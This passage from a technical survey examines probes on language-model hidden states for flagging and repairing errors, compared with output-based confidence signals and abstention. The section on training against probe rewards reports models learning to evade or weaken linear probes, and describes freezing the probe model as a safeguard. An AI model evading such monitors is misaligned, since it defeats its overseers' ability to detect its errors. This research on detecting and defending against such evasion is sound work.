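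Two of the models made too few errors for a reliable estimate. On the errors of the other 14, the probe predicted the right action 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight listed actions. The figure ranged from 8% to 65% across models. In most of the models, the probe was also wrong on most of the errors.

A probe might beat chance just by detecting which actions appear in the prompt. To test this, the team kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's answer followed the noun in the question, with an average accuracy of about 50%.

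The signed disagreement score is positive when the probe and the output agree and negative when they differ. It separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence, raising AUROC by 0.079 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126). Using the probe's confidence alone raised AUROC by only 0.003, so the benefit comes from comparing the probe's answer with the model's. The score's AUROC was also 0.065 higher than that of agreement among 16 sampled answers.

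The score's lead over predictive entropy was much less certain, at 0.025 with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible actions, and it needs neither a probe nor labels. The score beat entropy on all five models that solved more than half of the trials, but did worse on seven of the other eleven. A weak model's internal state often contains little information for the probe to detect, and if the probe is unreliable, its disagreement with the output is weak evidence of an error.

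### Repair that acts only on disagreement

For the repair experiment, the team used six pairs, a longer block of filler and eight of the models. They computed the average hidden state for each action. When the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the hidden state from the action the model had chosen towards the one the probe had named:

h′ = h + α‖h‖u.

Here u is the direction between the two averages, scaled to length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and α was 0.5. When the probe and the model agree, u is zero and the answer does not change. The procedure uses labels to train the probe but not to choose the correction.

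Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average (interval 6.6 to 28.0). The table below converts the published percentages into counts out of each model's 400 test trials. The last column gives the share of errors the method corrected when the researchers supplied the true label instead of the probe's answer.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Errors repaired | Right answers broken | Repaired with true label |
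|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 129 | 301 | 181 | 9 | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 129 | 277 | 175 | 27 | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 195 | 304 | 130 | 21 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 144 | 189 | 75 | 30 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 128 | 166 | 84 | 46 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 99 | 115 | 30 | 14 | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 355 | 363 | 17 | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 356 | 359 | 23 | 20 | 100% |

The method preserved 64% to 97% of the answers that were already right. The ratio of repaired to broken answers varied far more, from 20 to 1 on Pythia-1.4B to almost 1 to 1 on Qwen2.5-14B. The weaker models benefited most because an accurate model has few errors to repair and many right answers to break.

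The true-label results show that a repair works only if the probe identifies the right answer and the push can change the output. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, pushing toward the true label repaired 94% of errors, while pushing toward the probe's answer repaired only 31%, so a better probe would help a great deal. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even pushing toward the true label repaired only 18%, so a perfect probe would make little difference at that layer. A developer can run the true-label test on labelled cases before trying to improve the probe.

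For one-word answers, steering may be unnecessary. On six of the eight models, quadrupling the steering strength made no more right answers wrong, probably because the weaker steering had already switched nearly every flagged answer to the probe's choice. If so, printing the probe's choice would have worked about as well. Still, the experiment shows that the hidden state at that layer can control the answer.

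The team also tried writing the probe's answer into the prompt just before the question. In a separate test with eight pairs, this raised accuracy on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 28% to 69%, though steering had barely helped that model. The average gain across six models was 20.5 points, but OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already 94% accurate, lost 5 points. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) restated the true pair at regular intervals before the question in a similar task, and Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. A program that already has the true pair doesn't need the model to look it up, so this result is best read as an upper limit for repair through the prompt.

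Both the push and the probe work only under narrow conditions. When Ravulapalli and colleagues reran the experiment with a fixed layer and strength on four small models from outside the Pythia family, the push repaired only 13% to 38% of errors using the true label. When a later instruction in the prompt replaced an earlier pair, the probe's accuracy on errors fell to near chance. Patient records and contracts contain many such replacements, as when a doctor stops one drug and prescribes another.

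### Training the model on the probe's signal

A developer can also use a probe during training, so that fewer answers need correcting afterwards. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, but suggested it might work where their repairs had failed.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic correction on long factual answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each is false. The software then asks the model to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, provided the labels for training the probes. The trained probes cost about 90 times less to run than Gemini would have as the judge.

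The complete system reduced false claims by 58% when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from resolving the flagged claims, and 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, after which the model made fewer false claims in the rest of its answer. With the same monitor and the corrections left in the text, the untrained model made roughly 30% fewer false claims, so about half the benefit needed no reinforcement learning.

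The monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and about 15% of the claims it flagged were not false. Of the false claims it caught, the system replaced 22% with the right answer and retracted 36%. Gemini also graded the results, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both training and evaluation.

Training a model on a probe may teach it to produce hidden states that the probe scores well without improving its behaviour. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, looked for this effect in a small Gemma model, using two training methods. In preference training, a probe picked the least and most toxic of five responses, and the model learned to favour the least toxic one. The other method added the probe's toxicity score to the training objective as a penalty, so training could lower the score by changing the hidden states directly.

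Preference training with the probe cut toxic responses from 23% to 14%. Using a text classifier instead cut them to 11%, but toxicity was then harder to read from the hidden states. A newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.770 after training with the classifier, compared with 0.926 after training with the probe. The penalty weakened the probe used in training, whose AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. A new probe reached 0.973, so the information was still there. These results come from one training run per method, and the toxicity rates from only 100 prompts. Wehner and Fritz also cite work in which models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade standard linear probes.

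To keep the model from evading the reward probes, Prasad and colleagues ran them on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its hidden states. After training, the probes selected corrections about equally well from the hidden states of either model. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) similarly freezes the classifier that turns attention signals into rewards.

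Even if the model doesn't learn to evade the probe, such training may make the probe less useful as a flag. If training removes the errors that the probe detects, the remaining errors will tend to be those the probe misses. A clinic that trains its model this way should test the probe again on the new model's errors.

### Why repair worked on one task and failed on others

The look-up task is artificial, but this alone doesn't explain the success. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on an equally artificial puzzle, where it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94, but steering brought no consistent gain. In one of its best results, steering repaired five of 256 answers and broke three, using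 a direction that the team had optimised specifically to make right answers more likely.

Repair also seems to work outside artificial tasks. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. They then adjusted the hidden state so that the second probe's prediction matched the first's, and report higher accuracy than earlier steering methods. The room for improvement depended heavily on the subject. The probe for the right option beat the two main models by about 20 points on TruthfulQA, but had no advantage on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research.

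What the successful repairs share is a specific target for each question:

| Study | Form of the answer | What steering aimed for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | One word | The probe's answer to that question | 10–67% of errors repaired |
| Basu and colleagues | Free text | The average hazard that the model had caught | At most 24% of missed hazards corrected |
| Roy and colleagues | Short free text | Correct answers in general | No errors corrected |
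| Yuan and colleagues | Worked solution | Fewer signs of error in general | Accuracy changed by −6 to +4 points |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Search through a puzzle | Correct solutions in general | No consistent gain |

A correctness probe doesn't provide a specific target, and the hidden state may not contain the right answer if the model never computed it. In the look-up task, the answer is in the prompt and the model only has to select it. Triage falls between these cases because it has a specific target, "emergency", but the model has to write a whole paragraph of advice consistent with it.

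Where and when to push the model also matter. Ravulapalli and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model, using errors from a validation set, and pushed once, just before the answer. For longer text, a system would have to decide at every token whether to intervene. Liu tried this on medical questions, with a correctness probe as the trigger. Constant steering had made 63 correct answers wrong and corrected 39 wrong ones. The trigger removed most of the net harm but produced no gain, partly because the probe was trained on the last token of finished answers. When applied during generation, it rated 93% of tokens as more likely wrong than right, so it triggered steering almost all the time.

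Ravulapalli and colleagues did not test their method on the triage or trivia tasks, so nobody yet knows whether pushing the model towards "emergency" only when a hazard probe disagrees with its answer would work better than the steering Basu and colleagues tried.

### A rule for choosing between repair and referral

When there are only two possible answers, changing an answer does harm only if the original was right. Let b be the probability that the original answer was right, D the cost of breaking it and r the cost of a review. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, automatic repair is cheaper than referral when

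b × D < r.

On the scale used earlier, a missed hazard has a loss of 100, a false alarm 2 and a review 1. The message about the headache has a hazard probability of 90%, so the model's "routine" has a 10% chance of being right. Changing it to "urgent" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, compared with 1 for a review and 90 for releasing the original answer. With these losses, software should change "routine" to "urgent" when the hazard probability is above 50%, and refer the message to a nurse when it is between 1% and 50%.

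Changing "urgent" to "routine" when the probe favours "routine" is much harder to justify. A mistaken change carries a loss of 100, so the change is worth making only if the probability that "urgent" was right is below 1%.

With more than two possible answers, the rule also has to count wrong answers that are still wrong after the change. On Pythia-1.4B, where repair worked best, the probe and the model disagreed on about 236 of the 400 trials, and roughly 55 of those answers were wrong after the repair. Reviewing all 236 would be better than repairing them automatically if avoiding one error were worth more than about four reviews.

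The rule assumes that the change takes effect. Steering left most missed hazards uncorrected in the triage study, so a clinic would do better to replace the label and send a standard reply telling the patient to seek care now. Errors in the probe's probabilities matter far less when the software changes "routine" to "urgent" than when it does the reverse. Suppose the true probability of a hazard is 20%. If the probe gives 90% and the software changes "routine" to "urgent", the expected loss is 1.6, compared with 1 for a review. If the probe gives 0.5% and the software changes "urgent" to "routine", the expected loss is 20. A clinic can therefore automate changes to "urgent" with a fairly rough probe, but it should leave changes to "routine" to a nurse unless it has tested the probe on enough real messages to trust probabilities below 1%.

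## The case for relying on the model's output alone

Flagging an answer and correcting it both require access to the model's hidden states, which most users of the strongest models don't have. The developers run these models on their own servers and return text, sometimes with token probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that users often lose little without this access, because most of what researchers call hidden knowledge already shows in the output probabilities.

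A clinic could run an open model on its own computers, as Wang (2026) did in *Confidently Wrong* to test probes on financial questions. But it would have to accept a weaker model. In the October update of an index of general ability by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, the best model scored 58 and the best open one 46. A weaker model may add more errors than a probe can catch.

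### Five measures of confidence

Token probability is the simplest output-level signal. A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score for the whole answer. The score depends on wording as well as meaning. If a model is equally likely to write "see a doctor today" or "get seen today", each phrase receives only part of the probability, even though the advice is the same.

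Self-consistency is the share of repeated answers that agree, when the model answers the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers but groups them by meaning. Phillips and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and used a small language model to group those that implied each other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

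semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Suppose the clinic's model answers the message about the headache ten times. If seven answers call it routine and three call it urgent, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten call it routine, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, even though the answer is wrong.

P(True) scores an answer by showing it to the model with the question in a new prompt, asking whether it is correct, and comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false". Stated confidence is the model's own report, in words or numbers, of how sure it is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models choose among ten confidence levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did.

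| Signal | Extra computation | What the provider must return |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | One pass over the question and answer | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | One short query | Text |
| Self-consistency | Several complete answers, often 5 to 10 | Text |
| Semantic entropy | Several complete answers, plus comparisons of their meaning | Text |

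Repeated sampling looks affordable in triage, although Wang considers it impractical for most deployments. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at $40 per million output tokens. Ten replies of 300 tokens each would cost 12 cents, plus a little for reading the message, far less than a few minutes of a nurse's time. Models that reason at length before answering would cost more.

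### A model that always answered yes

Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. They built 600 arguments from 30 logical structures and 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time.

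A probe on layer 18 gave a different result. The team trained it on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. It separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of them correctly. A comparison of the probe with the answers alone would suggest that the model had hidden knowledge.

The team then looked at the scores that the model computes for the two possible answers just before it turns them into probabilities. The difference between them is the margin:

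m = score(YES) − score(NO).

The model answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Here every margin was, on average by 4.6 standard deviations, so the model always answered YES. But valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, and ranking them by margin gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. When the team raised the threshold from zero to about 2.93, so that smaller margins counted as NO, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They fitted the threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out.

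The correction doesn't need labels. Half of the conclusions were valid, so the team could set the threshold at the median margin, which also gave 81% accuracy. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, because they moved the average margin almost exactly to zero. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's.

In larger models, the probe had even less to add to the margin. The gap in AUROC between the two was 0.076 for the 0.6B model, 0.010 for the 4B model and 0.008 for the 8B model. The 8B model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 answers, which cut its accuracy to 84.8%. Using the margin with a fitted threshold instead of the written answer raised accuracy to 94.2%.

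Disagreements can be useful even when the gap is only 0.010. The 4B model made 82 errors, and the probe was right on 52 of them. Since the probe was 95.0% accurate overall, it must also have been wrong on about 30 answers that the model got right. Flagging every disagreement would therefore have sent about 82 answers, 7% of the total, to a reviewer and caught nearly two-thirds of the errors. Flagging answers with margins close to the threshold might have done as well, but Villuri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

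The threshold is also fitted to one phrasing of the question, and its accuracy was only 63–75% on phrasings with a very different average margin. When the 4B model had to answer "A" or "B" instead of YES or NO, its margin had an AUROC as low as 0.03. This means the margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which no choice of threshold can correct.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

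If a model's answers contain no information about the right answer, the margin and the probe together indicate why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks cases well, but almost always favours the same answer | Ranks cases well | A new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks cases well | Access to hidden states |
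| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

The always-YES model was mostly miscalibrated. To find a case where the information was absent, the team described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Every false position was the true end of another path, so a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.5. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no information to find. On paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin only 0.587. That gap was the closest the team came to finding concealment in the 0.6B model, but the probe was still far from reliable.

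The triage study compared the probe with keyword counts from Qwen's free-text replies. Qwen missed more than half of the hazards by that measure but raised fairly few false alarms, a result that a badly placed threshold could produce. The developer could test this by asking Qwen directly whether each message describes an emergency and ranking the messages by the margin between "yes" and "no", which the study didn't do. If the margin ranked them nearly as well as the probe, the clinic could lower the threshold and do without hidden states. If the ranking were close to chance, the case for a probe would be much stronger than it is now.

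### Errors that show in the text

Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to ordinary use. They trained a simple classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, and compared it with probes on the hidden states. Two strong language models graded the answers. For the 4B model, the text features reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, while the probe reached 0.818 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the text features did not improve performance.

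Only 5.5% of the models' answers passed strict grading, and the failures were mostly fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a classifier could recognise a wrong answer by its length and format. These features would help much less with a stronger model, which usually writes complete, fluent answers even when they are wrong. In the mathematics study by Yuan and colleagues, the wording of the first step was much less informative than a probe.

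The grading method mattered too. When the team graded answers by whether they shared keywords with the true answer, the proportion counted as correct rose to 15.7%, and the probe scored 0.856 against 0.870 for the text features. Keyword labels depend partly on wording, so anything that captures wording will predict them. The triage study also used keyword labels, so the same concern applies there.

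### Answers that are wrong every time

Agreement among repeated answers can't expose an error that the model repeats every time. Wang measured how often models make such errors on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings, such as the percentage change between two figures. Three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters each answered about 6,100 questions. For each model, Wang then drew eight more answers to every question it had got wrong and to a random sample of those it had got right. Wang called an original answer confident if all eight new ones agreed with it.

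A correctness probe averaged the hidden states over the answer, two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Among confident answers, it found errors better than any output-level signal, and better than a classifier trained to combine token probabilities with P(True):

| Model | Confident answers, share of all | Wrong among confident answers | Best single output signal | Combined output signals | Probe |
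|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 23% | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 15% | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 |

The last three columns give AUROC. The selection disadvantages the output signals because it keeps only answers on which the model's output hardly varies. But a system that relies on agreement would release exactly these answers. The probe's lead was largest on calculation and sign errors, where it scored between 0.70 and 0.81 and the combined output signals reached at most 0.61.

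Some of the probe's lead may come from the text. A probe that Wang trained on a copy of Qwen with random weights, which had learned nothing about finance or language, still reached 0.625 by picking up surface features of the questions and answers. The best output signals scored about the same on confident answers, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the random-weights test covered all answers from a smaller pilot. Wang did not test a classifier on the visible text, the control that undercut the probe results in Villuri and colleagues' writing task.

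For a reviewer with limited time, the advantage was real but modest. If reviewers check the 20% of Qwen's answers that look riskiest, the probe catches 45% of all errors, P(True) 37% and a random choice 20%. Qwen got about 301 of every 1,000 questions wrong. In a batch of that size, reviewers would check 200 answers:

| Choice of answers to review | Errors found | Errors left among 800 released answers |
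|---|---|---|
| Probe | 135 | 166 (21%) |
| P(True) | 111 | 190 (24%) |
| Random | 60 | 241 (30%) |

The probe finds 24 more errors than P(True) for the same amount of review, but a fifth of the released answers would still be wrong. With Llama, the probe caught 38% of errors, no more than the combined output signals did. On TAT-QA, a smaller set of financial questions, the probe had no clear advantage over the combined signals, and a probe trained on either benchmark did worse on the other.

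Wang tested Qwen3-8B, as did Villuri and colleagues, so the choice of model can't explain the difference between their results. The probe beat the margin by 0.008 on logical conclusions, and it beat P(True), the nearest equivalent of the margin, by 0.094 on all FinQA answers. A correctness probe may learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Wang found that a probe applied before the model had written anything scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on confident answers. The probe learns from thousands of graded answers, whereas P(True) uses none.

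### Why entropy can't reach a low error rate

Confident errors also limit how safe a system based on entropy can be. Suppose half of a model's answers have zero semantic entropy, and 15% of these are wrong. With any threshold, the system releases either all of these answers or none, because they have the same score, so the error rate among released answers can't fall below about 15%. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit with Ministral-8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where no entropy measure could bring the error rate below 15% unless the system withheld nearly everything.

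A correctness probe can help distinguish right from wrong answers that have the same semantic entropy. When Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions, many right and wrong answers had zero entropy, but the probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk score. For this model, a logistic regression combining both scores had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.888 for the probe alone and 0.844 for semantic entropy alone. On BioASQ, adding the probe also brought Ministral's error rate much closer to strict targets.

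Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining a probe with an output-based measure generally helps, but their detailed results support this mainly for measures that need less compute. Across four models and three datasets, adding the probe to token probability raised AUROC in ten of the 12 comparisons, while adding it to semantic entropy did so in only five. Each test had about 150 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that a system that already samples ten answers will usually gain from a probe.

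The clearest exception was MedicalQA, a set of difficult medical questions on which the models were right only 17–23% of the time. For Ministral, semantic entropy scored 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. The team also set target error rates between 5% and 30%. Ministral's actual error rate differed from the target by an average of 20 percentage points with semantic entropy alone and 53 with the probe added.

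The team attributes this result to probes being harder to calibrate when right answers are rare. Their training method may also have contributed, because the logistic regression learned how much weight to give the probe from the same questions the team had used to train the probe, where a probe looks better than it is. Wang avoided this problem by using held-out probe scores, and found that combining the probe with the output signals beat the probe alone in five of six tests.

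### Models that decline to answer

A model can also decide for itself when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions on obscure facts, and it got 63.7% right. When they added the option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6%, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. The model gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. Its instructions may have encouraged it to abstain by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

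GPT-4o's token probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions from the same source. If that held for the test questions, a developer who released the 43% of answers with the highest probability could expect more than 90% of them to be right. A threshold written into the prompt is a poor substitute. When the team told GPT-4o to abstain below a given level of confidence, it abstained far too often. With the threshold set at only 46%, it abstained half the time when its measured confidence was 80%.

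Training can make abstention more selective, at least for questions that lack necessary information. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) told a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B to abstain if a question was unanswerable, then trained the original, without that instruction, to match the copy's token probabilities. They needed only ten training steps on a single problem, which was about the cost of a phone call and omitted the initial price per minute.

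| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions solved | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| After training | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Before training, the model's written reasoning often identified the missing information, but the model still answered in 42.7% of those cases. Training cut this to 4.5%. A probe for unanswerable questions scored 0.957 before training and 0.955 after, so the hidden states already contained the information and training changed how the model used it. In this case the output alone would have been enough even before training, since the reasoning mentioned the problem for nearly four out of five unanswerable questions. Li and Gu caution that their method may not help with factual errors that neither the hidden states nor the instructed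 copy detects.

Leading models still differ widely in how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields including health and law. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered only in part, or declined. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

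A model with a low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily know more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test page, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, Fable answered 90% of the questions with an error rate of 24%, and Carbon answered 63% with an error rate of 7%. If a person handles every question the model doesn't fully answer, Carbon is the better choice whenever avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 1.5 extra reviews. In triage, where avoiding a missed hazard may be worth as many as 100 reviews, Carbon is clearly better.

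### When a probe adds information

Whether a correctness probe beats repeated sampling seems to depend a good deal on the model. The table compares their AUROC for finding wrong answers in four studies, which cover financial questions (Wang), trivia (Phillips and colleagues), mathematics (Yuan and colleagues) and medical questions (Liu). The last column uses semantic entropy for trivia and agreement among answers for the rest.

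| Task | Model | Probe | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | Qwen3-8B | 0.786 | 0.651 |
| Trivia | Qwen3-4B | 0.888 | 0.844 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.953 | 0.823 |
| Financial questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Trivia | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.884 |
| Medical questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.610 | 0.804 |

The probe did worse than repeated sampling on all three Llama tests. It did better on all three Qwen models, except that the two were almost level for Qwen3-4B on the biomedical questions. This is probably because Qwen's answers vary less, which leaves repeated sampling less variation to measure. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer every time on 82% of the financial questions, compared with 36% for Llama. Sometimes neither the internal state nor the output predicts correctness well. Kumaran and colleagues found that hidden states in Gemma 3 27B predicted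 right answers with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for output probabilities.

Before building a probe, a developer can sample several answers to each of a few hundred labelled cases and count the errors on which all the answers agree. If there are few such errors, repeated sampling can find most of the model's mistakes, though it may send many cases to review. With Llama, a system that released only unanimous answers would have withheld 64% of all answers. If there are many such errors, as with Qwen, the developer needs a signal that doesn't depend on variation in the answers. For an open model, this could be a probe. A clinic that uses a closed model could have a second model question the first, as Sedoc and colleagues did with two Claude models, though some wrong answers will remain.

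## What a disagreement says about the answer

When a probe contradicts a model's answer, the answer is not necessarily wrong, and the model did not necessarily "know" better. Several early papers compared such cases to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that interpretation on two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In its opening example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe on the model's hidden states favours "no".

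### Confabulation, heterogeneity and "deception"

Liu and colleagues sorted disagreements by the confidence of the output and of the probe. In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the probe has low confidence. Asked whether Sting is a police officer, the model might put 95% on "yes" while the probe puts only 55% on "no". In "deception", both have high confidence and the probe is right. In the same example, the probe would put 95% on "no". Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier papers and keep it in quotation marks because a confident contradiction doesn't show an intention to mislead. Heterogeneity appears only across many questions, when the probe is more accurate on some and the output on others. For instance, the probe might be more reliable about musicians and the output about chemistry.

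Most of the disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. The team used three sets of questions with two possible answers each: BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science exams) and CREAK (true or false statements). On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the probe was wrong where the output was right nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and it also produced many errors by the probe. GPT-J's accuracy was as follows:

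| Source of the answer | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the output's beat the probe alone in four of six combinations of model and question set, so the output contained information that the probe lacked.

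The CREAK result is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. GPT-J's output did no better than guessing on CREAK, and the team tried only one prompt template per experiment. A model that nearly always favours the same answer, like the one that Villuri and colleagues corrected with a new threshold, would also produce many confident contradictions. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on such examples, its output beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though it did 1.7 points worse on BoolQ.

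### How often the answer is wrong

With two possible answers, either the probe or the output is right in every disagreement. Let A_p and A_o be the accuracy of the probe and the output, D the share of cases on which they disagree, and q the share of disagreements in which the output is wrong. The probe's lead in accuracy comes entirely from the disagreements, so A_p − A_o = qD − (1 − q)D, which gives

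q = 1/2 + (A_p − A_o) / (2D).

On BoolQ, the probe on GPT-J was 0.7 points more accurate than the model's output. If the two had disagreed on 20% of the questions, the output would have been wrong on only 52% of those and on 35% of the rest, so a reviewer would gain little from the flag.

Even a probe that is only slightly more accurate than the model can make disagreement a good flag for errors if disagreements are rare. In the logic study by Villuri and colleagues, the 4B model and its probe disagreed on only about 7% of the conclusions. The model was wrong in 63% of those cases, but in only 3% of the cases where the two agreed. In the triage study, the counts imply that the model was wrong in at least 89% of disagreements, although the keyword method and the mix of invented and real messages probably inflate that figure.

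A developer needs labelled cases to measure the output's error rate both when the probe disagrees with it and when the probe agrees. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't determine either rate.

### A corrupted input and a wrong answer

The formula assumes that the probe predicts the answer. In the arithmetic study by Goel and colleagues, the probe instead predicted whether an earlier step in the problem contained a wrong number.

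The team generated 500 problems with two to four steps. To corrupt a problem, they replaced the result of one step and carried the wrong value through the steps that followed. They used five types of error: adding one, using the wrong operation, confusing units, multiplying by ten, and confusing a percentage with its remainder, such as 30% with 70%. The probe detected corruption with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and still scored above 0.91 on a type of error left out of its training. The best measure based on token probabilities reached 0.694. Stated confidence did not help, because it took only two extreme values, and the error rates at both were similar.

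Yet among the corrupted problems, the same probe could not identify the ones where the corruption had made the final answer wrong. Both results can hold because they concern different comparisons. Suppose the probe gives a score of 0.99 to each of 100 corrupted problems and 0.01 to each clean one. It detects corruption perfectly. But if the corruption changes the final answer in only ten of the 100, the probe can't pick out those ten, because all 100 have the same score. The probe's training labels recorded only whether a problem contained a wrong number.

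Hidden states may still contain information about failure. The team never trained a probe on failure, and the correctness probes that Yuan and colleagues trained on other mathematics problems predicted wrong answers. The estimate for each model is also rough. The percentages for Qwen3-4B are consistent with a test set of 86 problems, of which it solved 25 without corruption, so the corruption could have made at most 25 correct answers wrong. Similar results across all five models make the finding more convincing than a result from one model would.

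Goel and colleagues also tried three automatic responses to the probe's alarm. The simplest was to tell the model to recheck its work. Another was to have it redo the previous step. In the third, called branch-and-pick, the model wrote several continuations and the software kept the one with the lowest probe score. On 65 corrupted problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave these results:

| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
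|---|---|---|
| Instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, branch-and-pick corrected four wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones. The authors prefer it because it spoils so few correct answers, although redoing the step had a larger net gain on Qwen and branch-and-pick makes generation take roughly ten times as much computation. Redoing the step worked well when the model had confused units (seven answers corrected, one spoiled) and badly when it had confused percentages (two corrected, four spoiled), but each type had only 9 to 16 examples.

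The probe raised an alarm on 96–100% of the corrupted problems. After the model redid the previous step, the alarm rate fell to 32–39%, but accuracy improved far less. Removing the fault the probe had detected usually didn't produce a right answer, which is expected because the models also failed most of the clean problems.

A probe trained to predict the right answer can be much more informative. In the look-up task of Karim and colleagues, a final-layer probe recovered the right value in 74% of the cases where the model had chosen the wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. However, the team trained that probe only on errors, and no one knows in advance which answers are errors in deployment.

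### Errors that resemble recall

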